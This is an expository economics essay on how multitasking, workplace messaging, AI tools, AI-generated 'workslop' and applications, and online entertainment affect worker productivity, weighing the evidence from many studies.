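Working on several cases at once can delay them even if switching takes no time. Suppose a judge has two cases that each need five days of work. If she finishes one before starting the other, they end on days 5 and 10, an average of 7.5 days. If she alternates between them every day, they end on days 9 and 10, an average of 9.5. Her output per hour over the ten days is the same, but the parties in the first case wait four days longer for a decision. The judges' long trials therefore hurt the people in them, but lost concentration may explain only part of the delay, or none of it.

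A scheduling change at Rome's labour appeal court suggests that courts can avoid some of this delay. Bray, Coviello and colleagues (2016), in *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary*, persuaded six judges to prioritise the oldest case instead of the hearing that had waited longest, so that they finished more cases before opening new ones. Over the following years, their cases took an estimated 12% less time, based on a comparison with 44 judges who kept the old system. The six judges achieved this without working longer hours or giving up control of their courtrooms. However, they chose to take part, so the evidence is weaker than if judges had been randomly assigned to the new system.

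*Information, Technology and Information Worker Productivity* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Van Alstyne, 2011) shows how doing several things at once can help. It uses data from a recruiting firm, including five years of accounts covering more than 1,300 executive searches and 125,000 emails from ten months. Recruiters often have to wait for candidates to return calls or clients to arrange interviews, and those with other searches can work on them in the meantime. Email and databases made this easier. Employees who used IT more brought in more revenue, mainly because they could handle more projects at a time, not because they finished each one sooner.

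Recruiters who took on more projects brought in more revenue up to a point, and less beyond it. The researchers compare this to a motorway, which carries more traffic as cars join it until congestion slows everyone down. If their equations use natural logarithms, as is usual, revenue peaks at the equivalent of about three and a half or four whole projects, counting a half share in two projects as one. The average partner or consultant carried about four, so most of the firm's senior staff were probably near the best load.

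The downward half of the curve is less certain than the upward half. Busy and idle recruiters might differ in other ways, and clients might bring in clusters of valuable projects at certain times of year. The curve remained after the researchers controlled for job level, season and permanent differences between recruiters, but nobody assigned the projects at random. *Information, Technology, and Information Worker Productivity* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Van Alstyne, 2012), the published version, reports in its abstract that each extra project adds less output than the one before, but mentions no decline there. People who cite the study as proof that digital multitasking reduces output are relying on the earlier version. They are also applying a result about searches that last about 200 days to people who switch windows every minute.

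### AI and wider jobs

AI could reduce switching by handling messages and small tasks, or increase it by giving each worker more things to start and supervise. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, saw switching increase at an American technology company with 200 employees. They described their research in the Harvard Business Review in February 2026, while it was still in progress. Ye spent eight months observing employees at work and in meetings, and interviewed more than 40 people about how they used AI. The interviews covered engineering, product, design, research and operations (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect*).

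Ye told Laura Counts of UC Berkeley Haas that work had become more intense in three ways. Employees took on tasks that colleagues used to do or that nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts at lunch, before meetings and in the evening, because starting a task had become so easy. They also worked on several tasks at once, for example by leaving AI to run in the background while they reviewed code or sat in a meeting. Some ran several AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little direction) at once. The company had not ordered most of this extra work.

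Employees said they had momentum and new abilities while using the tools, but when they looked back over their days, some felt busier, more stretched and less able to switch off. Ye sees a risk that managers will come to expect the extra work. She describes a cycle in which people who can do more produce more, others expect more of them, and the pressure makes them expand their work again. She also thinks constant switching and too little rest could eventually impair judgment and cause mistakes.

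Her observations are persuasive about strain and how it can build up among people who are enjoying their work, but they are weaker evidence about productivity. The researchers did not compare the company with a similar one without AI, and the company they studied may have been unusually keen on new tools. An employee who produces 20% more by working 20% longer has not raised output per hour. If the employee produces 40% more in that time, output per hour has risen by about 17%, even if the employee feels more tired. Unrecorded evening work would exaggerate the measured gain per hour, as it could have in the Norwegian study.

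The example of the recruiting firm suggests why AI might have both effects. While an agent spends fifteen minutes on a task, a worker can gain time by doing another, as a recruiter can while waiting for a call. But each agent also finishes at a moment the worker did not choose, and the worker then has to remember what it was doing and decide what happens next. With enough agents running, adding another would no longer help. Nobody has yet measured how many that is, and the number should rise as agents need less supervision.

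### The longer days of AI users

Data from workplace-monitoring software cover far more people than Ye could observe. In autumn 2026, ActivTrak published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), an analysis of 9,140 employees at 467 companies from April to September. Sugue (2026) reports the main figures in *AI use lengthens workdays by up to 90 minutes, study*. AI users had workdays of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 for non-users. Heavy users, who spent more than 45 minutes a day on AI in at least five sessions, worked 18 minutes more after hours. Their stretches of uninterrupted focus averaged 37.8 minutes, compared with 48.2 for light users.

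A difference between users and non-users does not show that AI lengthened anyone's day. People who work long days have more time to reach 45 minutes of AI use, so they are more likely to meet the definition of a heavy user. People in demanding jobs may also have more reason to use AI. Only 18 minutes of the 90-minute gap come after hours, which suggests that much of it comes from differences in normal schedules. Wilkins (2026), in *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day*, takes the figures as a sign that automation is backfiring and that workers are becoming less efficient. But ActivTrak recorded computer activity, not how much useful work people finished.

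The figures on switching are less alarming than the headline. Heavy AI users changed applications 1.1 times an hour and non-users 0.95 times, a difference of little more than one switch in an eight-hour day. Mark's email experiment recorded 37 changes of window an hour, so many more that ActivTrak must be counting something else. Switching varied more with how people reached the AI. Those who used AI built into their main software switched 0.6 times an hour, less than people who did not use AI, while those who used it in a browser switched between 1.7 and 4.2 times. Part of this difference reflects their jobs, because software engineers are more likely to have built-in tools and operations managers are more likely to use a browser. But if the design of the tool explains even half of it, employers could prevent much of the extra switching by buying better-integrated software.

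ActivTrak's earlier results are not fully consistent with the 90-minute figure. HRTech Cube's *ActivTrak* summarises a report in which AI users worked only 8 minutes longer a day than other people and had 27 minutes less focus time. Newport's *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?* describes a larger ActivTrak analysis, which used data from 164,000 workers and compared AI users' activity in the 180 days before they began using AI with the 180 days after. This design is better because it removes the permanent differences between people who use AI and people who don't. AI users' time on email and chat more than doubled, and their focused work fell by 9%, with almost no change among non-users.

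Newport thinks AI is repeating what happened with email, which made each message quicker to send and led workers to fill their days with messages. ActivTrak's comparison has a weakness, because people may start using AI when they change jobs or take on a big project, which would also bring more messages. ActivTrak's *State of the Workplace* also found that the average employee's workday fell by 2%, from 8 hours 53 minutes to 8 hours 44. That average includes people who did not use AI, so it is consistent with longer days among users, but workdays did not lengthen overall as AI spread. One of Newport's readers also objected that ActivTrak sells software for monitoring employees and has an interest in findings that make managers want to monitor them.

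The video-meeting company Zoom, which also has a commercial interest in the subject, reports the opposite. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026) describes Zoom research in which workers used AI to save 30 minutes a day and spent some of that time on errands and exercise. The two findings may be compatible. If ActivTrak measures the workday from a person's first activity to the last, someone who goes to the gym for an hour in the afternoon and finishes an hour later than usual has a longer recorded workday without having done more work.

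A randomised experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues studied 6,000 workers at many companies for six months and gave half of them an AI tool built into their email, documents and meetings. Workers given access, including those who didn't use the tool, spent an average of 1.4 fewer hours on email each week. For those who did use it, the estimated reduction was 3 hours, or 25%. This is the opposite of the doubling ActivTrak reported, and random assignment makes it much stronger evidence of the tool's effect.

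Workers in the experiment changed habits they could change alone, but not those that required coordination with colleagues. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) reports that access to the tool did not change the number or mix of their tasks either, so their jobs did not widen like those at Ye's company. The paper also cites Danish research in which about 8% of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks, rising to 17% where employers actively encouraged AI. People in that research put most of the time they saved into other work. Employers' expectations may therefore explain part of the contrast with Ye's company. The tools may also explain part of it, because the experiment tested an early office assistant in its first year on the market, before many people were running several agents at once.

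## Messages that are cheap to send and costly to read

Many interruptions at work begin when somebody else sends a message. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, explained in 1971 that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as rabbits use up lettuce. As a result, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in the economics blog Conversable Economist, 2015).

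Simon thought that recipients bear most of the cost of information. He suggested that his friends include their reading time when working out what a newspaper cost them. The answer usually alarmed them, but not enough to cancel their subscriptions, and he accepted that the benefits might still outweigh the cost. He also argued that a computer or new department saves an organisation attention only if it takes in more information than it sends out. A department that reads ten reports and circulates one page meets this condition, but one that simply adds an eleventh report does not, even if the report is accurate.

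### When a message is worth sending

People choose their own newspapers, but at work the sender usually chooses who will receive a message. Suppose that a message brings its sender a benefit b and costs the sender c. It reaches n readers, each of whom gains v from it and spends r on reading it. If all of these are in minutes of working time, a sender who considers only their own time will send the message when

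b > c

But the message saves time for the whole group only when

b + nv > c + nr

Suppose an employee has a question about an expenses form. An answer would save her 6 minutes (b = 6), and she could ask all eight of her colleagues (n = 8). Each of them would learn something worth 1 minute (v = 1) but spend 3 minutes on the question and the replies (r = 3). By paper memo, asking everyone would take her 10 minutes of typing and copying, which is more than she would save, so she doesn't ask. By email, it would take 1 minute, so she sends the question and gains 5 minutes. Her colleagues lose 2 minutes each, or 16 in total, which leaves the office 11 minutes worse off than if she hadn't asked.

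The result depends on the number of readers. If she emailed only two colleagues, they would lose 4 minutes in total and the office would still gain 1 minute, but if she emailed three, the office would lose 1 minute.

Easier sending also makes some useful messages possible. Suppose the question concerned a mistake in the form that was wasting everyone's time, and each colleague gained 4 minutes from the exchange. The office would benefit even from a paper memo, but the employee would lose 4 minutes by writing one and probably wouldn't bother. With email she sends the question, and the office gains 13 minutes. The inequality shows how a technology that saves time for every person who uses it can waste time overall, but data are needed to determine how often this happens.

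AI lowers c, and it can also raise r because long messages no longer take the sender much effort. But it could lower r if the recipient has an AI system that reads and filters the messages.

### Models of congestion

Everyone reads the message in the expenses example, but economists have also studied what happens when people receive more messages than they are willing to read. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, starts from the fact that the sender knows what a message contains, while the receiver has to spend time finding out. A charge on sending makes senders do more of the sorting, because they will pay only for messages they expect somebody to want. Van Zandt found that when sending is cheap, a tax can leave every sender better off if the senders get the revenue back as lump sums, or if they know accurately enough which receivers are likely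 to be interested. Each firm then stops writing to people who would probably ignore it, and its messages face less competition for its best customers' attention.

Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, add the reader's own decision about how many messages to open. Their reader can't judge an envelope from the outside, so she opens letters at random. She stops when opening one more would cost her more effort than the average letter is worth to her. Firms keep joining in until the last one only just covers its costs:

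(letters opened ÷ letters received) × profit from an opened letter = cost of sending a letter

Suppose a reader opens 20 letters a month and each letter costs a firm $1 to send. If 100 letters arrive, each has a one-in-five chance of being opened, so a firm needs to make $5 from an opened letter to break even. If the cost falls to 10 cents, firms with less to offer start writing too, and the number of letters might rise to 400. Each then has a one-in-twenty chance of being opened, and a firm can break even by making only $2 from an opened letter. The reader still opens 20 letters, but her chance of seeing any particular one of the most valuable offers has fallen by three quarters. If the new letters are also worth less to her, she will open fewer than 20.

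Anderson and de Palma compare the overuse of attention to overfishing. Anyone may use it for free, and each sender takes some without considering what is left for the others. They show that a small tax on sending raises total welfare when there is congestion. When sending is so expensive that people read everything they receive and would like more, a subsidy is better. A tax alone can't produce the ideal result, because readers ignore the senders' benefit when they decide how many messages to open.

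Anderson and de Palma discuss several remedies. Bill Gates suggested charging a penny or less for each email. This would hardly affect ordinary users, but Anderson and de Palma mention a criminal network that could send 10 billion messages a day, which would cost $100 million at a penny each. Other researchers proposed that senders put up a small deposit and lose it if the recipient dislikes the message. Americans can also join a Do Not Call list to stop telephone marketing. Anderson and de Palma think this is better than banning the calls, although too many people join because they don't consider what the callers lose.

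These models suit settings where readers can choose which messages to open, such as advertising or job applications. The inequality describes office messages better, since an employee can't leave her manager's email unopened just because the average email is dull. It also shows a weakness of postage. A charge equivalent to 6 minutes would have stopped the wasteful question about the expenses form, but also the useful one.

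### Messages inside companies

In 2025, Microsoft published some of the largest figures on message volume, using data from its own office software. The average worker received 117 emails a day, skimming most of them in under a minute, and 153 messages on Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. Emails with 20 or more recipients had risen by 7% in a year, while one-to-one threads had fallen by 5%. This shift is a bad sign because a message with many readers is more likely to take more time than it saves.

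If an email takes 30 seconds on average and a chat message takes 10, these messages take up 84 minutes a day, or about 17% of an eight-hour day. This estimate doesn't account for their benefits. Many of them carry the instructions, answers and decisions that make up the job.

Microsoft says a meeting, email or chat interrupts employees every two minutes, or 275 times a day. According to its notes on method, this figure describes the 20% of users who receive the most messages and invitations, and the 275 interruptions are spread over 24 hours. Yet the "average worker" in Microsoft's data receives 270 emails and chats a day, almost as many as the busiest users. Either those averages also describe unusually busy people or Microsoft counted the messages differently. An email also doesn't interrupt a recipient who leaves it to deal with later in a batch. Microsoft sells AI tools and presents AI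 as a way out of the overload, so it benefits if the problem looks severe.

Averages can also hide how unevenly companies spread the work of answering messages. *Collaborative Overload*, a 2016 Harvard Business Review article by Rob Cross, Reb Rebele and Adam Grant, reported that the time employees spent on collaborative work had grown by at least half over two decades. In most of the companies they studied, 3% to 5% of employees provided 20% to 35% of the valuable collaboration. People who answer quickly and well attract more questions, so answering takes the most time from some of a company's most useful staff. Their time is probably worth more than the sender's, so a message has to be more useful to justify the time they spend on it.

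Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) separated tools for finding information from tools for communicating, using data on American and European manufacturers. Better information tools, such as databases for plant managers and design software for production workers, were associated with more independence for the people who used them, while communication tools, such as internal company networks, were associated with less. The researchers suggest that employees who can look up an answer will decide more for themselves, but if asking the boss becomes easy, more decisions move up to the boss. The study covers who makes decisions, not how much a firm produces, and the link may not be causal. But the distinction matters for whether distraction offsets productivity gains, because a search uses the searcher's own attention, which gives them good reason to stop when it no longer helps, while a question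 to a manager uses the manager's attention.

Newport makes the broadest case against email in his 2021 book *A World Without Email*. He argues that companies drifted into organising work around constant, unscheduled messages without anyone having chosen this as the best way to work. In one of his examples, IBM in the 1980s gave its internal email system enough capacity for the messages employees were already sending by other means. Within days, they were sending several times as many. The inequality predicts this kind of increase when sending becomes easier.

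Companies may keep using email even if it makes them less productive on balance, although a rival could in theory drop it, produce more and take their customers. Newport's explanation is that offices generally leave professional staff to organise their own work, so nobody is responsible for fixing a way of working that everybody shares. If one employee stops answering messages, she annoys her colleagues and still receives their messages. The lost time also doesn't appear in a budget, unlike the software subscription. And a company can't easily drop email while its customers and suppliers still use it.

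Competition is a strong reason to doubt Klein's claim that the burden of email and Slack outweighs their benefits. Companies have had about thirty years to notice such a loss, and some would surely have profited from avoiding it. The recruiters studied by Aral and colleagues also brought in more revenue when they used IT more. But competition gives a company no reason to abandon a tool that saves an hour and wastes forty minutes, so Newport may be right that companies could get far more from email than they do, even if they are right to keep it.

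Newport expects AI to make the same problem worse. His *AI Isn't Breaking Work. It's Already Broken* discusses a survey of 6,000 digital workers. On average, they estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week, but only 13% thought their company was performing any better. Rebecca Hinds, who heads the Work AI Institute, gave the Financial Times three possible reasons. Workers may forget the time they spend waiting for AI agents, ignore the effort of moving between several AI tools, or use some of the saved time to look busy. Newport finds all three familiar from email and Slack. The contrast between 11 hours and 13% is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures are impressions and most employees know much more about their own week than about their company's results. One of Newport's readers also pointed out that the survey's sponsor sells a remedy for one of the problems the survey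 identified.

### Workslop

AI can make a document look finished before anyone has thought it through. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* uses "workslop" to mean AI-generated content that looks good but lacks substance, such as polished slides, long reports and code without context. The sender saves time, but a colleague has to work out what is missing and supply it.

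BetterUp, which sells a staff development platform, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers online in September 2025. In the previous month, 40% had received workslop, which is AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. Recipients estimated that each incident took about two hours to deal with. BetterUp estimates the cost at $186 a month for each employee who receives workslop, or $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 staff.

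These figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, because applying it to all 10,000 employees would give an annual cost of about $22 million. Averaged over the whole workforce, the loss is about $74 per person each month. For an employee who costs $50 an hour, that is an hour and a half, or a little under 1% of working time. A loss of that size would be worth preventing, but would cancel AI's benefits only if those were also very small.

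The true loss could be larger or smaller. Respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI and estimate from memory how long incidents took, and people probably remember the most irritating incidents best. The survey doesn't show how much poor work the same people received before they had AI, so some workslop may have replaced bad reports that colleagues used to write by hand. But respondents couldn't report workslop they failed to notice, and a plausible but wrong report may do more damage than an obviously empty one. BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the result, since the same page promotes its product as a way to turn AI investments into better performance.

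### Job applications

Hiring provides better evidence, because online job platforms record what applicants send and what employers do. When writing takes effort, a careful letter is what economists call a signal, because it reveals something about its writer. A well-suited applicant can write a convincing letter fairly easily, while a weak one would have to work harder and so may not bother. If a machine writes a good letter for anyone, employers have more to read and learn less from it.

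In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, a site where employers hire people for small tasks. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each application was tailored to its job, and compared the periods before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

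| Coding jobs on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average words per application | 89 | 111 |
| Average minutes from opening the job post to applying | 1.5 | 1.1 |

An employer who read every application would have gone from about 2,600 words per job to about 6,900, for a job that typically paid a little over $100. Each applicant spent less time, but there were so many more applicants that their combined time rose from roughly 43 minutes per job to 68. Employers filled jobs at about the same rate as before, so the extra applications mostly added competition for the same work. AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase in applications, since the share of workers who had never won a job on the site also rose, from 71% to 84%.

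Before ChatGPT, employers paid close attention to how well an application was tailored to the job. An improvement of one standard deviation raised an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26. This made sense, because tailoring reflected effort, and applicants who tried harder were more likely to complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, those that took less effort tended to look better tailored.

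Galdin and Silbert then simulated hiring on the site if employers could learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers could compare little except price. The combined benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because applicants no longer spent time writing and employers paid lower wages.

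*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studies a cover-letter writing tool that a job site introduced in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use it, so the researchers could compare them with workers who couldn't. Access made letters better tailored and may have raised workers' chances of hearing back from an employer, though the evidence for the second effect is weaker. Across the market, the link between tailoring and hearing back weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters had used it, so people who still wrote careful letters themselves got less credit for them.

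Employers adapted by relying more on workers' records on the site. The link between those records and hearing back from an employer grew 22% stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion in the five months after the launch, which suggests that the market coped, at least at first. But Galdin and Silbert estimate that visible characteristics such as past work explain only about 3% of the differences in ability, so a worker's record is a poor substitute for an informative letter. Relying on records also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because they don't have one.

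*The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) applies Simon's reasoning to this problem. People who choose among many documents often treat style as a clue to substance. Bad grammar, for example, can make them doubt a research paper. AI removes many of these clues, so people have to examine the substance itself, which takes much longer.

### Research papers and software flaws

arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers, often before a journal has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions meet basic standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced on behalf of arXiv that each person could submit only two papers a month from October 1, 2026. Submissions had taken eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then only two years to double again, to 40,363. Those 40,363 papers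 also led to almost 9,000 support requests to staff and moderators. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and that AI has put this limit in doubt. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time. He said this can delay other people's good papers for days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). Before the cap, arXiv had already tried narrower rules. It had stopped accepting certain kinds of computer science papers, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and threatened one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work.

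The cap works somewhat like Van Zandt's charge on sending. An author with five papers has to decide which two are most worth submitting, and knows more about them than a moderator does. Unlike a charge, the cap doesn't favour people with money. But it also stops an author from submitting all five when all are good, even if they would be worth far more than the time needed to check them. Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv is letting its volunteers' time determine how much science enters the record each month. Someone who uses AI and automated laboratories may now get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi thinks arXiv should adapt to that pace. This is a fair criticism of the cap as a permanent policy, but in the short run, good papers can wait weeks behind careless ones if there is no cap.

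The cap may also be easy to avoid. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to take turns submitting. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October, roughly 4% more than in September. One month is too little to judge the policy, and October is a day longer than September. The cap could also help moderators without reducing the total if it kept out the worst papers while other authors submitted more good ones.

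Software developers face a similar flood of security reports. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports it had received that year were AI slop. Only about 5% of all its reports had identified a genuine vulnerability. Each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours. If three people work for an hour on each report and one report in twenty is genuine, the project puts in 60 hours of work for every real flaw.

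AI has since become very good at finding real flaws, and developers now receive reports faster than they can fix the flaws. Better reports save the time that Stenberg's team lost on false ones, but somebody still has to reproduce each flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. A limit like arXiv's would be dangerous here, because attackers could use AI to find the flaws that went unreported.

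## Entertainment during work and after it

People choose entertainment for themselves, whereas a colleague's message takes up working time whether or not the recipient wants it. Entertainment can lower output in two ways. Watching videos during paid hours lowers output per hour. Working fewer hours to play games lowers total output, but not necessarily output per hour.

Suppose an employer pays a worker for 40 hours a week and she makes 10 units an hour, or 400 in all. If she spends two of those hours watching videos, she makes 380 units and her measured output per hour falls to 9.5. If she instead cuts her paid week to 38 hours and plays games in the other two, she also makes 380 units, but her output per hour is still 10. Entertainment could therefore directly slow growth in labour productivity only if it takes place during paid hours.

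### Estimates of time wasted online

Estimates of how much paid time people spend on personal internet use are often high and rarely reliable. *What's Interrupting Your Workers at Work and How to Stop It*, a trade press article from HR Exchange Network, repeats the common claim that employees waste "upwards of two hours a day" on surfing, messages and online games. That is a quarter of an eight-hour day, and employees could produce a third more if they worked those two hours as productively as the other six. Some figures are impossible. *Online Distractions, Website Blockers, and Economic Productivity* (Marotta and Acquisti, 2017) quotes an infographic claiming that Americans spend over 12 billion hours a day on social networks, which would be more than 37 hours a day for each of about 320 million people.

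Even careful surveys can disagree because they count different activities or cover different workers. One may include lunch breaks or messages to colleagues, and another may cover only office workers, who have more chances to go online than nurses or drivers. Respondents also have to add up dozens of short visits from memory, and some will play them down. Surveys also can't show what people would have done otherwise. For example, a receptionist who reads the news while waiting for the next visitor has lost no output.

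### Blocking websites and banning phones

Experiments avoid some of these problems by taking the entertainment away and measuring the effect on people's work. Marotta and Acquisti recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses pay people to do small online tasks, and had them all install Freedom, an app that blocks chosen websites on phones and laptops. After two weeks, the researchers randomly divided 455 people into three groups. For one group, the app blocked Facebook and YouTube for six hours every weekday. People in the second group could choose what to block and when. For the control group, the app blocked nothing, so any benefit from just installing a productivity app would show up there too.

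People with the compulsory block completed about eight more tasks an hour than the control group and earned about 80 cents an hour more. In the first week of blocking, their hourly earnings rose by about 24% relative to the control group's. They also made fewer mistakes in a proofreading test. The margin of error on earnings is wide, however, ranging from a gain of about 3% to one of about 60%. In the second week, the blocked group's hourly earnings fell roughly to their starting level. They were still ahead only because the control group's had fallen by about a quarter, which is hard to explain because the control group's app did nothing.

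The people who chose their own settings showed no significant gain. About 30% never used the app, and the others blocked sites for an average of only an hour and a half a day. Some said that they couldn't decide what to block, or that they set short periods so they could soon return to their favourite sites. Distraction reduced these workers' earnings because they were paid only for tasks they finished. They still did little to limit it, and salaried employees have even less reason to.

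A stricter block is not necessarily better. Marotta and Acquisti found signs that the compulsory block lowered the hourly earnings of the heaviest media users. A later experiment, which Marotta contributed to in its early stages, compared partial with complete blocking of social media, and gradual with immediate blocking, among 217 Americans over four weeks. *Less Is Not Always More* (Chen and Chan, 2026) reports that partial blocking increased working time by the equivalent of 6.2 days a year, while complete blocking reduced it by 20.3 days. In a year of 250 working days, that is a gain of about 2.5% and a loss of about 8%. Gradual blocking worked better than immediate blocking. Chan told the University of Minnesota's Carlson School that people who lose social media completely go through something like withdrawal, which also distracts them. The experiment measured working time, not output,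 so its figures are not directly comparable with the 24% rise in earnings.

Mark, Iqbal and Czerwinski (2017), in *How Blocking Distractions Affects Workplace Focus and Productivity*, tested blocking software in ordinary workplaces. Their 32 information workers rated their own productivity significantly higher during five days with the software than during the five days before. Employees may therefore welcome such a tool, but the workers knew when it was running, and that knowledge or a quieter second week could have raised their ratings.

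Employers can't easily block websites on an employee's own phone, but they can ask the employee not to use it. In 2015, researchers at Trier University in Germany tested such a request on 121 students hired for one shift of about three and a half hours. The students phoned households to recruit people for a survey about television. Each worked alone in an office for a flat €30 and didn't know about the experiment. About a third had no rule about using their own phones. The others had a sign on the wall forbidding it, though nobody enforced the ban. Half of these signs added that the employer trusted the students.

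| Average per student | No ban | Ban | Ban with message of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers dialled per minute | 1.43 | 1.55 | 1.62 |
| Completed interviews | 4.15 | 3.83 | 4.70 |
| Breaks of more than five minutes | 1.45 | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Students with either sign dialled almost 11% more numbers per minute, and far fewer of them said they had used their phones more than once. But their employer wanted interviews, and the two groups with a ban completed an average of 4.26, only 3% more than the group without one, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain in interviews, but it is a reason for caution about results from simple tasks. Dialling depends mostly on effort, while persuading a stranger to answer questions also takes patience and tact, which a few extra minutes at the desk may not improve.

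These experiments suggest that online entertainment noticeably reduces output for some employers, perhaps by several per cent where the work is repetitive and people do it alone. They don't support the idea that a typical company could recover a quarter of its working day by blocking a few websites.

### Breaks and older ways of idling

One reason is that people need breaks. In *Temptation at work*, an experiment by Bucciol, Houser and Piovesan, some participants had to resist joining others who were watching a funny video for ten minutes. They did worse on their next task than people who hadn't been tempted. The researchers argue that resisting uses up willpower, an idea psychologists dispute. Annoyance at missing the video could also explain the result. Either way, an office that bans the internet until five o'clock may lose some of the productivity it hopes to gain.

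It is less clear that social media makes a good break. In *Overcoming Distractions during Transitions from Break to Work*, Tseng, Lee and colleagues agree that breaks help people work but note that online breaks easily turn into long periods of idling. A video feed has no natural end, unlike a cup of coffee. *Social Media Use at Work* (2026) tested whether social media breaks affect student employees' focus by helping them recover or by overloading them with information. It found no evidence of the within-person effect it examined, but with only 42 participants it could have missed a modest one.

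People also wasted time at work before the internet. A headline in Canadian HR Reporter, *'The new smoke break'*, compares social media to cigarette breaks. If an employee now spends 40 minutes a day on personal browsing but would once have spent 30 on cigarettes, newspapers and chat, the internet has added 10 minutes of lost work, or about 2% of an eight-hour day. Only this increase can offset the internet's productivity gains, but most surveys of personal browsing report the total time.

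The experiments give mixed evidence about how much online idling replaces other kinds of idling. Regular users of Freedom told Marotta and Acquisti that they tended to find new distractions when the app blocked their usual ones. The students in Trier, however, took about half as many long breaks when told to put away their phones. But they were alone in a closed office with little else to do, so employees with colleagues to talk to might replace more of the lost entertainment.

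### Video games and young men's working hours

Entertainment outside paid hours can compete with work for people's time. American men aged 21 to 30 spent 60% more time on video games and other recreational computing in 2014–17 than in 2004–7, an increase of 2.7 hours a week. Their working hours also fell by more than those of older men. Better games might have drawn them away from work, or they might have lost work for other reasons and filled the time with games.

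Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, used time diaries to separate these explanations. Work became scarcer in some states and industries than in others, especially after the 2008 financial crisis, so the researchers could see how people used free time they had not chosen. Young men who had 1% more leisure spent about 2.5% more time on recreational computing, a bigger response than in other groups. The growth in young men's total leisure alone would have raised their computing time by 22%. The researchers attribute the other 38 percentage points to better games and computers.

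They estimate that this improvement in games made young men's free time 2.5% more valuable to them, which lowered their working hours by 2.2%. That is nearly half of the fall in young men's hours in the diaries between 2004 and 2017, and nearly three quarters of the amount by which their hours fell more than older men's. Better games had no such effect on older men and a much smaller one on women.

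The evidence that young men came to prefer games to other leisure is strong, because their total leisure time grew while the time they spent on all other leisure fell. The evidence that games reduced their work is weaker. Nobody observed men giving up jobs or shifts to play, and the 2.2% estimate depends on an assumption about how strongly people cut their hours when free time becomes more enjoyable. The method also treats any general change in taste as an improvement in technology. Aguiar and colleagues attribute most of the loss of work during the recession to causes other than games, such as weak demand for workers.

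Even if the estimate is right, the effect on the whole economy is small. If men in their twenties work a tenth of all hours, a 2.2% fall in their hours lowers the total by about 0.2% over more than a decade. This could raise average output per hour slightly, since young workers tend to be less experienced and produce less per hour than average.

### Rachel's model of free entertainment

*Leisure-Enhancing Technological Change* (Rachel, 2022) proposes a way that even leisure outside work could slow productivity growth. It models an economy in which companies called platforms give away entertainment, such as television or social media, in exchange for people's time and attention. The platforms use this attention to sell advertising to other firms. Each firm advertises to gain an advantage over its rivals, but when all of them advertise equally, the advantages cancel out. The platforms still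 use the advertising revenue to develop more entertainment.

People in the model divide their time between work and leisure, and a wider choice of free entertainment makes leisure more enjoyable. If M is the number of free products and ζ (zeta) measures how much they improve leisure, then in the long run

hours worked per person are proportional to 1 ÷ M^ζ

With Rachel's value of 0.33 for ζ, each 1% rise in the number of products reduces hours by about 0.33%.

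Shorter hours alone would lower output without lowering output per hour. The slowdown in productivity comes from researchers, who work shorter hours like everybody else and so produce fewer new ideas. In the model, long-run growth follows

TFP growth = growth in total research hours ÷ (1 − φ)

where φ (phi) measures how much existing knowledge helps people find new ideas. Rachel sets it at 0.5, which makes TFP grow twice as fast as research hours. If the population grows by 1% a year and everyone's hours stay constant, research hours also grow by 1%, and TFP grows by 2%. With free entertainment, hours per person fall by 0.4% a year. Research hours then grow by only 0.6%, and TFP by 1.2%. Output per person grows more slowly still, by about 0.8%, because people are also working less.

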